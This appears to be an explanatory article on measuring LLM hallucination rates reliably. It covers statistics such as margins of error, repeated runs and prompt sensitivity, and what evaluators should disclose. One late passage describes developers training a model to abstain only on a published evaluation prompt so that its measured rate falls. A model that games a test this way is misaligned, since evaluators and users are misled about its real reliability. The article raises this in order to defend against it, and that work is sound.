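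- How did the person find the example? A first attempt at a randomly chosen question is much better evidence about a rate than the worst result of an evening's search.
- How many other questions did they try, and how many times did they repeat this one? Ten repeats of one question are not a test of ten questions.
- Can someone else get the same result with the same prompt and settings? One failed attempt doesn't disprove the example, since the model's replies can vary.
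- If there is a percentage, what is it a percentage of, and did the evaluator choose the questions because models tend to fail on them?
- Does the conclusion require only that the model can do this, or that it often does?

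## How many questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs does a reliable rate need?

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions and gets 30 fabricated answers, while a colleague asks the same model 100 similar questions and gets 24. The colleague's questions may be easier, the prompt may be worded differently, or random sampling may have happened to produce fewer fabrications. The table shows which remedies reduce each of these sources of variation.

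| Adding more | Choice of questions | Choice of wording | Chance in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reduces it | No effect | Reduces it |
| Wordings | No effect | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Runs | No effect | No effect | Reduces it |

Adding questions averages out both differences in difficulty and the randomness of sampling, because the model samples a new answer for each question. But if a system prompt raises the hallucination rate by 5 percentage points, it will do so whether the evaluator uses 100 questions or 10,000. The evaluator can detect this effect only by trying other wordings.

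The grader can also introduce error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that if a grading model is harsher on one system than on another, only using more graders, not more questions, reduces that bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes noise that averaging removes from sensitivity to the evaluator's choices, including prompt, temperature and grader.

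### The margin of error on a rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. If a model fabricates answers to a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate contains the population's rate about 95% of the time. These are the results for a measured rate of 30%.

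| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | ±9.0 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | ±4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±0.9 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. With 100 questions each, chance alone could easily produce the difference between the two evaluators' rates of 30% and 24%.

The relevant *n* is the denominator of the rate, which may be smaller than the number of questions in the benchmark. The 86% rate in the earlier example covers only 430 of the 1,000 questions, so its margin is ±3.3 points rather than the ±2.1 points that 1,000 questions would give.

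### No fabrications in 30 answers

The formula fails when a model fabricates nothing. When *p* = 0, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that finding no fabrications on any number of questions proved a rate of exactly 0%.

A better method is to ask which true rates could plausibly have produced the clean result. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no fabrications in 30 independent answers is (1 − *r*)<sup>30</sup>. That chance is 55% for a rate of 2%, 21% for a rate of 5%, and 5% for a rate of 9.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean run of 30 therefore rules out a rate of 20% or 30%, but not a rate of 9.5%.

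When a larger sample of *n* answers contains no fabrications, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 independent answers without a fabrication to claim a rate below 1%. The ordinary formula is also unreliable for small samples with a few fabrications. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a position paper that advises against using it for fewer than a few hundred questions.

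### Why repeated runs don't count as new questions

Asking 100 questions ten times each gives a less reliable rate than asking 1,000 different questions once, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

If an evaluator runs each of *N* questions *R* times, the variance of the average (its squared standard error) is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

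where σ<sub>b</sub>² measures how much the model's chance of failure differs between questions, and μ<sub>w</sub> measures how much its results vary between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

Zhou and colleagues measured these terms with 16 models and 99 programming problems, using two prompts and five runs per prompt at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so the later runs mostly repeated the first. Treating the 495 runs under one prompt as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for generalizing to new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

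Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most. This limit depends on the benchmark and the temperature. In a hypothetical test that Miller describes, where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, unlimited runs would remove two-thirds of the variance and narrow the interval by 42%. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when a model's responses to the same question often differ, for example when it abstains on some runs and guesses on others.

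A few repeats are also worth having because a single run can't show how much the answers vary. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate this variation.

The calculation changes if the evaluator cares only about one fixed set of questions, such as the 50 that customers ask most often. The difficulty of those questions then adds no uncertainty, and repeated runs can make the rate as precise as the evaluator likes. For Zhou and colleagues' fixed set of 99 problems, the interval from 495 pooled runs was about twice as wide as necessary. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimate accuracy on the fixed set ("benchmark accuracy") separately from accuracy on the wider population ("generalized accuracy").

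Different questions can also be related. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and some multilingual tests translate one question into ten languages. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar the results are within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

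HalluHard's claims may also not be independent, because each conversation contains several. GLM-4.7's legal hallucination rate is 67.7%. The margin of error would be ±2.4 points if all 1,500 claims were independent, and ±9.2 points if the claims in each of the 100 conversations were either all true or all false. The real margin is probably between the two.

### A stable average with changing answers

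Suppose a model fabricates answers to questions 1 to 30 of a 100-question test. With a different prompt, it fabricates answers to questions 16 to 45. The rate is 30% both times, but the result changes on 30 questions. An evaluator who compares only the rates would conclude that the prompt made no difference.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this pattern prompt multiplicity. They tested for it in 16 open models on eight benchmarks, varying the prompts to suit each benchmark. For TruthfulQA, they put six worked examples in 50 different orders. For Wiki-FACTOR, which tests facts from Wikipedia, they used ten automatic paraphrases. For the medical benchmark Med-HALT, they kept the wording and shuffled the answer options 20 times.

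On Med-HALT, most of the models in the main results changed their answers to at least half of the questions across the shuffles. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy was about 35%, with a standard deviation of under half a percentage point, yet it changed its answer to about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was almost equally accurate but changed its answer to only 31%. The two models would look the same on a leaderboard, although Llama2-13B-Chat was guessing far more often.

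A consistency check would miss an error that a model repeats every time. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose the antibiotic tetracycline for a pregnant patient in every order of the options, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy.

A question counts toward the 60% if even one of the 20 shuffles produces a different answer, so the figure can be high even when the model rarely departs from its usual answer. If each shuffle had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, about 46% of questions would count as changed, although the model gave its usual answer 97% of the time. The measure also grows with the number of prompts, so Med-HALT's figures with 20 variations aren't directly comparable with TruthfulQA's with 50.

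Ganesh and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer. They call a question prompt-sensitive if this probability is below 0.8. If a model picks one option in 18 of 20 shuffles and another in two, the question scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and is not prompt-sensitive, but a 17 to 3 split lowers the score to 0.745, which is below the threshold. By this measure, Med-HALT still had much more inconsistency than TruthfulQA, where most errors stayed the same whatever the prompt.

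All eight benchmarks were multiple choice, so they needed no grading model, but the tested model could not abstain in its own words. Shuffling the options also changes the layout rather than the wording. The study is good evidence that averages can hide unstable answers, but weaker evidence of how often rewording a question would lead a current chat model to fabricate a different fact.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with every prompt wording. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with the polite prompt on one question and 63 points lower on another. Across all 198 questions, these effects cancelled out, and the difference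 between the two prompts was not significant.

They published only the 20 largest gaps for individual questions and did not correct for the number of questions. With 100 runs per prompt, the smallest of these gaps, just over 20 points, could be due to chance, but a gap of 60 points is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The effects of wording don't always cancel out. Instructions to be brief made most of the models in Phare worse at resisting false stories, and an instruction to guess almost eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that rewording prompts without changing their meaning can substantially change models' scores and rankings. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a given change will shift the average or only change which questions the model gets wrong, so testing one wording is not enough to establish a rate that holds for others.

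### Different outputs at temperature zero

Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model should have answered each question the same way all 100 times, but it often didn't. With the standard prompt, the share of questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs was 18 percentage points lower than the share it got right in most runs.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to the way servers handle many requests at once. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

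A server groups requests from different users into batches. The number of requests in a batch affects how the software divides up and orders its sums, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from that token.

According to Thinking Machines, the software repeats its results exactly when it receives an identical batch of requests, so the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, a common explanation for varying results, isn't the main cause. But users can't control which other requests share a batch with theirs, so their results can still vary.

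To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 replies were identical. The changed software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

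Outputs with different text can both be true, as both versions of Feynman's birthplace are. The effect matters for a hallucination rate when a token that begins an abstention and one that begins a guess are nearly tied. Thinking Machines did not measure how often that happens. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that runs reasoning tasks repeatedly, also found that results varied between runs under greedy decoding.

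Even perfectly repeatable answers would not make the rate more reliable. Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer's score is 1/4. Differences between questions account for 1/12, and chance variation in the answers to each question accounts for the other 1/6, which repeated runs can average away. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either right every time or wrong every time. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs, such as Roig's eight, can't reduce it.

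Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the chance of a correct answer is instead spread evenly from one-third to 100%, the model's accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

### Comparing two settings on the same questions

To find out whether one prompt causes more fabrication than another, an evaluator should test both prompts on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard under both prompts, so their difficulty largely cancels out.

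Suppose a model fabricates answers to 60 of 200 questions with prompt A and 48 with prompt B, a difference of 6 percentage points. If the evaluator used a separate set of 200 questions for each prompt, the margin on the difference would be ±8.7 points, which is too wide to rule out no difference. With the same 200 questions, the margin depends on how many results changed:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)}$$

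Here *b* is the number of questions that got a fabricated answer only under prompt A, *c* is the number that got one only under prompt B, and *d* is the difference between the two rates.

| Only under A | Only under B | Under both | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 44 | 6 points | 1.7 to 10.3 |
| 40 | 28 | 20 | 6 points | −2.0 to 14.0 |

The rates are 30% and 24% in both rows, but only the first row gives good evidence that prompt B causes less fabrication. A reader who sees only the two rates can't tell which row applies.

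Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than in estimating one model's rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
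| Paired, many runs averaged | 2–4 points |

Across many model pairs, Wang found that chance in each run usually contributed more to the variation in paired differences than the choice of questions did. Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from repeated runs, but they mainly looked at the precision of a single model's score, where differences in question difficulty dominate. Pairing removes much of that variation, so chance makes up a larger share of what remains.

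Small differences still require many questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, assuming that their scores have a correlation of 0.5 and don't vary between runs. He mistakenly gives the variance of the paired difference as 1/9, but his assumptions lead to 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible, because real answers vary between runs.

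### A design with 200 questions, five wordings and four runs

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 questions, words each one five ways and runs every version four times, and 30% of the 4,000 answers are fabricated. Treating the answers as independent would give a margin of error of ±1.4 points, which is much too narrow.

A realistic margin depends on where the variation comes from. For any one wording, the variance of a single answer is about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. As an illustration, suppose 0.12 of this comes from lasting differences between questions, 0.03 from questions that react differently to the wordings, and 0.06 from chance in each run. Suppose also that each wording shifts the whole rate up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (a variance of 0.0004). With *Q* questions, *W* wordings and *R* runs, the variance of the measured rate is

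$$\frac{0.0004}{W} + \frac{0.12}{Q} + \frac{0.03}{QW} + \frac{0.06}{QWR}$$

The table compares this design with other ways to spend the same number of answers, and with a single run of 200 questions.

| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | ±7.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 20 | 4,000 | ±6.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 4 | 4,000 | ±5.3 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | ±4.2 points |
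| 800 | 5 | 1 | 4,000 | ±3.1 points |

Running one wording 20 times barely reduces the margin of error compared with running it once. Using 800 questions in five wordings gives the smallest margin of these options, but requires writing and checking 600 more questions. With only 200 good questions, an evaluator can't do much better than ±5 points, however many answers the model gives.

The design is better at comparing wordings, because all five use the same questions. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points between two wordings chosen in advance. The detectable difference would rise to about 8 points with one run instead of four, and to about 11 with separate questions for each wording. An evaluator who tests all ten pairs of wordings needs a stricter standard to avoid false alarms, which raises the detectable difference to nearly 8 points. This design would probably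 detect the effect of brevity on the worst-affected models in Phare, but probably not a 2-point effect.

Four runs per wording are too few to identify the individual questions for which the model's answers depend on the wording. If a model fabricates an answer to a question half the time under each of two wordings, there is still about a 1 in 128 chance that it will fabricate all four answers under one wording and none under the other. With 200 such questions, one or two would show this difference by chance. Meincke and colleagues could identify individual questions because they ran each one 100 times per prompt.

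The evaluator would also learn little about how much the rate varies with wording. If the five wordings produced rates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation across all similar wordings could plausibly be from 1.2 to 5.7 points. And if all five were polite requests for a short answer, the results would not cover prompts that allow the model to abstain.

Even if none of the 4,000 answers were fabricated, as many as 1.5% of similar questions could regularly produce fabricated answers. This limit comes from the 3/*n* rule, with *n* as the 200 independent questions. Using all 4,000 answers as *n* would put the limit below 0.1%, which is too low because repeated answers to the same question are not independent. None of these margins allows for selection, such as keeping only questions that an earlier model had failed.

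## What should evaluators disclose about prompts and sampling?

Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly when they asked the questions as written. The rate rose to 76.7% when they added that only fully correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. Either figure would be accurate, but a reader couldn't interpret it without knowing the prompt.

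Evaluators should disclose enough for a reader to rerun the evaluation and judge whether its conditions resemble ordinary use. These two purposes require different information. The exact version of the testing code helps someone rerun the evaluation but is little use to most users. They benefit more from a note that the company's app searches the web by default, which helps them judge how closely the test matches the way they use the app.

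### What to record

To rerun a test, a reader needs all the text the model received, in order: the system prompt, the question template, any worked examples and any prefill. Evaluators should write "none" for anything they didn't use, because a missing entry could also mean nobody recorded it. Any instruction about abstaining should have its own entry, even though it is part of the prompt, because it can change the hallucination rate as much as it did for GPT-5-mini.

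Evaluators should record the model's version, the date and the access route, such as the company's app, its API or another company's servers, because a product name alone doesn't identify the model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different providers' servers. For example, one provider may allow less text in the prompt or store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory (quantisation). The guidance also asks evaluators to report whether the model's safeguards were on. Safeguards can affect a hallucination rate because they can make a model decline a question it could have answered, which a grader may count as an abstention.

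The next entries are temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort, output limit and tools. A setting the evaluator left alone can be recorded as "provider default", but defaults change, so the entry also needs a date and the documented value if there is one. If the model had web search, the number of searches it made is more informative than a note that search was on, because models don't always use the tools they have.

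Readers also need to know how the evaluator turned replies into a rate: the number of runs, the rule for choosing among replies, the grader and its prompt, and the counts of right, partly right, wrong and abstaining replies. With those counts, readers can calculate the rate over any denominator.

The grader's entry should include how often it agreed with people and whether anyone checked the answer key. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes the effect of a faulty key in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Agents that confidently solved a task looked overconfident because the key marked them wrong. When the researchers used only tasks free of known grading errors, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. In a hallucination test, a faulty key would cause a correct answer to be counted as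 a fabrication.

Evaluators should also list the settings they tried and discarded. Suppose ten prompt wordings all have a true hallucination rate of 30%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 100 questions. On average, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 23%, so publishing only that rate would make the model look better than it is.

The International Network recommends keeping records of discarded settings and adjusting prompts on different questions from those used for the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the result, though it notes that a large set of questions needs a smaller share for adjustment. The suggested split makes a measured rate much less precise. With 1,000 questions, only 200 to 300 would remain for the result, and the margin of error on a rate of 30% would grow from ±2.8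 points to between ±5.2 and ±6.4.

### A specimen record

This record describes an invented evaluation of an invented model, Larch 3.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often developers who use Larch 3 without web search get false answers about bridges |
| Questions | 500, on the opening years, designers and lengths of European bridges; all have an answer |
| Model | Larch 3, version of 12 August 2026 |
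| Access | The company's own API, 2–3 September 2026, safeguards on |
| System prompt | "Answer the question in one sentence." |
| User message | The question alone |
| Worked examples | None |
| Prefill | None |
| Abstention instruction | None |
| Tools | None; web search off |
| Reasoning effort | Medium, the API default |
| Temperature | Provider default, documented as 1.0 |
| Top-p and top-k | Provider default, values not public |
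| Output limit | 4,000 tokens; no reply reached it |
| Runs | Three per question, 1,500 replies in total |
| Selection rule | None; every reply counts |
| Discarded settings | One other system prompt, tried on 40 separate questions, with 12 wrong replies |
| Grader | Another company's model, with a public prompt; it agreed with a human grader on 194 of 200 replies |
| Counts | 870 right, 420 wrong, 210 abstentions |
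| Hallucination rate | 28% of all replies, 33% of attempted answers, 67% of replies that were not correct |
| Uncertainty | ±3.6 points on the 28%, treating the three replies to each question as one group |
| Differences from ordinary use | App users get the company's system prompt and web search; many developers send no system prompt |
| Public material | Code, prompts, and every reply to 100 of the questions; the other 400 questions are private |

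Someone who uses Larch 3 through the app can see that the 28% doesn't describe their situation. A researcher rerunning the test can't confirm the top-p value and has only 100 of the questions, but can compare new replies to those questions with the published ones. The grader disagreed with the human on 3% of the checked replies. If all those errors went the same way, they would move the rate by 3 points, nearly as much as the sampling margin.

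### Extra duties for an elicited example

An elicited example needs four more facts: that the settings were non-standard, how many attempts the evaluator made, how often the behaviour appeared, and what happens under default settings. Suppose the evaluator prefills Larch 3's reply with "The designer was" and publishes an invented name. An adequate caption would be:

"We wrote the first three words of this reply. We asked Larch 3 about 60 bridges, once each, and chose the reply with the most detailed invention. The model invented a designer for 42 of the 60 bridges when we supplied the opening words and for 9 of the same 60 at default settings."

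The comparison with default settings is the most useful part because it shows that the behaviour also occurs without the prefill, and that the prefill makes it much more common. An evaluator who didn't test the default settings should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that the example is typical.

An example produced with ordinary settings can still be hand-picked. Kalai and colleagues open their *Nature* article with three chatbots' wrong answers to "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Their methods section gives the prompt, the date and the three products, which is much more than most screenshots include. But it doesn't give the number of other acronyms they tried, or how often each model would repeat its answer. It lists ChatGPT's model as "GPT-5 (auto)", a mode in which the software chooses the model, so the underlying model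 is uncertain. They also write that the models "chose to (or did not have access to) search the web", which is probably missing a "not". A separate entry for tools would make such a slip easier to catch.

### What current guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of *NIST AI 800-2* on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft gives voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July 2026, the International Network built on the draft in its own guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests.

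The table compares the two. Its column on NIST's draft relies on descriptions by the Princeton researchers and in *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article from the French-language news site DCOD.

| Item | International Network | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Record the templates and each change | Document the test's settings; consider sensitivity to prompts |
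| Sampling values | Document and justify them | Document the temperature |
| Reasoning effort | Report it with the results | Document it |
| Number of runs | Document it | Treat it as a scoring setting |
| Uncertainty | Report it | Include it in the statistical analysis |
| Individual results | Keep full logs | Consider reporting results for each question |
| Transcripts | Keep them | Release them, as an emerging practice |

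Keeping logs and publishing them are separate duties. An evaluator could follow much of the network's advice by storing the prompts and replies privately. That would help in an internal review but wouldn't let an outside reader rerun the evaluation.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further by making several runs a basic requirement and asking evaluators to report how much results vary for each task. Their comment draws on a study of 14 models, with five runs per task, in which the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. For a hallucination rate, even two or three runs would show readers whether a model fails on the same questions each time.

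They also give a good reason to publish transcripts. They examined full records of agents' work on τ-bench and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models, which the final accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

The International Network also mentions the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The last two closely match the test for disclosure, since external validity concerns whether a result holds in real conditions and reproducibility concerns whether someone else could get the same result. But the reproducibility requirement does not by itself determine which settings the public can see.

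ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, argues more broadly that evaluators should share enough about their methods for readers to interpret the results, assess the quality and limits of the test, and decide whether to deploy a system.

This guidance is not specific to hallucination. The International Network covers tests of what models can do and excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely models are to behave in a certain way. A hallucination rate reflects both, because it depends on the model's knowledge and its tendency to guess. The network's recommendations on sampling and graders apply well, but they don't cover prefill, permission to abstain or the denominator, which readers of a hallucination rate most need to know.

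### What leaderboards and developers publish

kluster.ai publishes an unusually full account of its *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*. It gives both system prompts in full, the order of the messages, the temperature, the datasets and the denominator, which is all prompts. Some of the model names end in "FP8", a compressed number format, which tells readers about quantisation.

The document test's system prompt ends with an instruction to be concise and use "three sentences maximum", which may affect the rates. Brevity made many models worse at rejecting false stories in Phare, but here it could also leave a model less room to add unsupported facts. Readers can consider these effects only because the full prompt was published.

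The published examples are just as useful. The passage supplied with the question about the tennis players Jonathan Stark and Henri Leconte describes Stark as an American and then states that "he" helped France win the Davis Cup. Two passages seem to have run together, so the model had to answer from a faulty document. In another example, about an expensive doughnut, the graded text begins with the model's reasoning about what the user wants. If the grading tool normally receives the reasoning too, it could flag a false idea that the model later rejected.

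kluster.ai does not give the number of runs, top-p, the output limit, the test dates or, for the reasoning models in its ranking, the reasoning effort. The main table has no margins of error, and the second, third and fourth models are only 0.2 percentage points apart, a difference that chance could explain.

Missing details make discrepancies between results hard to explain. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters has a hallucination rate of 6.16% in the main ranking but 5.04% in kluster.ai's comparison of prompt arrangements, although both are described as using the same prompt, questions, temperature and grader. The other eleven models in the comparison have identical figures in both. The gap is 112 replies out of 10,000, which is probably too large to be due to chance if the replies are independent. It could come from a second run, a change on the server or a copying error, and dates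 and run numbers would help narrow down the cause.

Artificial Analysis discloses some of what kluster.ai leaves out, including the number of runs and the reasoning effort. Its temperature rule for AA-Omniscience is harder to apply because it makes exceptions for developers' recommendations, so a reader who wants to rerun the test needs the temperature used for each model as well as the rule.

Developers' own figures need the same details. If a company revises a rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, publishing the checkpoint, scaffold and run behind each figure lets readers tell whether the revised figure is a new measurement or a correction.

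Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, give a nearly complete record of their *Nature* experiments. They report the identifiers of the models they reached through OpenRouter, the month of the main tests, the grader, the number of questions and the prompts, and they made their code public. They state that they used OpenRouter's defaults for the remaining settings. This is accurate, but those defaults may be different when someone reruns the code later.

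### Which settings should the published rate use?

Evaluators who disclose all their settings must still choose which ones to use. They could give every model the same prompt, which makes a ranking easier to interpret. The International Network recommends always grading models in the same way but is more flexible about prompts. If a prompt suits a model badly, the result is a poor guide to what the model could do with a better one. A fixed prompt can also favor some models over others. An instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 37% to 46% but left Gemini 3 Pro's at 71%. Evaluators can't always use the same sampling settings for every model either, since some developers no longer let anyone change the temperature.

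Using each developer's recommended settings avoids handicapping a model, as could happen if evaluators ran Gemini 3 at a temperature that Google warns may cause loops. But it also gives the developer some control over the test. A company could recommend a very cautious system prompt for evaluations, and its published hallucination rate would fall even if no customer used that prompt. A sensible compromise is to accept recommended sampling values, which many users get by default, but to accept a recommended prompt only if the company's own product uses it.

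A hallucination rate meant to inform users should be measured under typical conditions, which differ between the API and the company's app. Evaluators with the resources to measure both should publish a separate rate for each, because an average might not accurately describe either one.

Evaluators can also use deliberately hard conditions, such as a false detail in every medical case or a request for software that does not exist, to produce many failures for researchers to study. The resulting rate can help compare models or safeguards, but it would be misleading to tell hospital patients that two-thirds of a chatbot's replies contain such errors. The International Network suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk and average accuracy to describe typical performance.

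Evaluators who want both a ranking and a realistic hallucination rate can run the same questions under a fixed prompt and under each model's defaults. If the models rank the same way both times, the choice of setup matters little for that comparison. If the ranking changes, evaluators should report both rankings.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call "open-rubric" scoring. The evaluator repeats the test with several penalties and reports a score for each.

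They tried this with four models on SimpleQA. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it.

| Model | Right, no scoring rule in prompt | Right, told to guess | Right minus wrong, no scoring rule in prompt | Right minus wrong, scoring rule in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
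| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

All four models scored better when the prompt stated the scoring rule, and the order of the lower three reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Grok 4 when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but lower than both when it did. Grok 4 seems to have been much more willing to abstain when the prompt gave it a reason to. The researchers caution that this was not a controlled comparison of models, because they used default settings and did not equalise costs.

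Stating heavier penalties also showed that the models were overconfident. When an error lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The proposal is also meant to stop accuracy rankings from discouraging safer models. The researchers tested a safeguard that draws two answers and abstains if the same model judges them inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard cut wrong answers but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. A company judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. With a stated penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score.

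The safeguard also seemed to help when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, with gains of one or two points. But abstaining is pointless under that rule, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt to pick the better of two answers. The gains therefore come from choosing between answers, not from abstaining.

A comparison of GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini shows what an undisclosed scoring rule can do to an accuracy ranking.

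| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no scoring rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate in the first comparison and GPT-5-mini in the second. The instruction to guess gained GPT-5-mini about 6 correct answers per hundred questions at the cost of 56 more wrong ones.

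Open-rubric scores are seriously limited as a guide to everyday use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something. A model could adjust perfectly to stated penalties and still guess freely when none is stated. Evaluators should therefore publish results from prompts without a scoring rule alongside the open-rubric scores.

### Objections to full disclosure

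The most common objection concerns test leakage. Public questions can end up in a model's training text, and the model may then reproduce answers it would otherwise have lacked. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI, quoted in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, argues that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale therefore held back the data for its new chemistry test. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data the agency keeps private, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

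Norman and colleagues take the opposite view for hallucination tests and call for the questions, code and scores to be public. Secrecy keeps outsiders from finding a garbled passage or a wrong answer key. The risk of leakage is a reason to withhold questions, but not settings. An evaluator can publish the system prompt, sampling values, grader and counts without revealing any test questions, and can release a sample of questions that it then stops using. DCOD reports that NIST's draft also recommends "canary strings", unique sequences of characters placed in test material so that evaluators can later check whether a model was trained on it.

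Evaluators still need to disclose attempts when the questions are private. Norman and colleagues recall a 2015 contest in which a team claimed a 10.2% relative improvement over the previous best result. It later emerged that the team had submitted 200 different models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. Even if a team never sees the questions, it can keep submitting until one of its models scores well by chance.

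Companies may also want to keep their system prompts confidential. Outside evaluators who test an app usually can't see its system prompt, so they should record it as unknown and give the date of the test. The result still describes what users of that app received. A company that tests its own product could state whether the prompt permits abstention, asks for short answers or encourages web search. It could also run the same questions through its API without the confidential prompt and publish both hallucination rates. Readers would still have to trust the company's description, and a single omitted line might matter, so an independent auditor with access to the full prompt would be better.

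If evaluators publish their prompt, a developer could also train a model to abstain after that exact wording, which would lower its hallucination rate on the test but not elsewhere. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping a few equivalent wordings private. If a model abstains far more often with the public wording than with the private ones, the published rate is probably too low.

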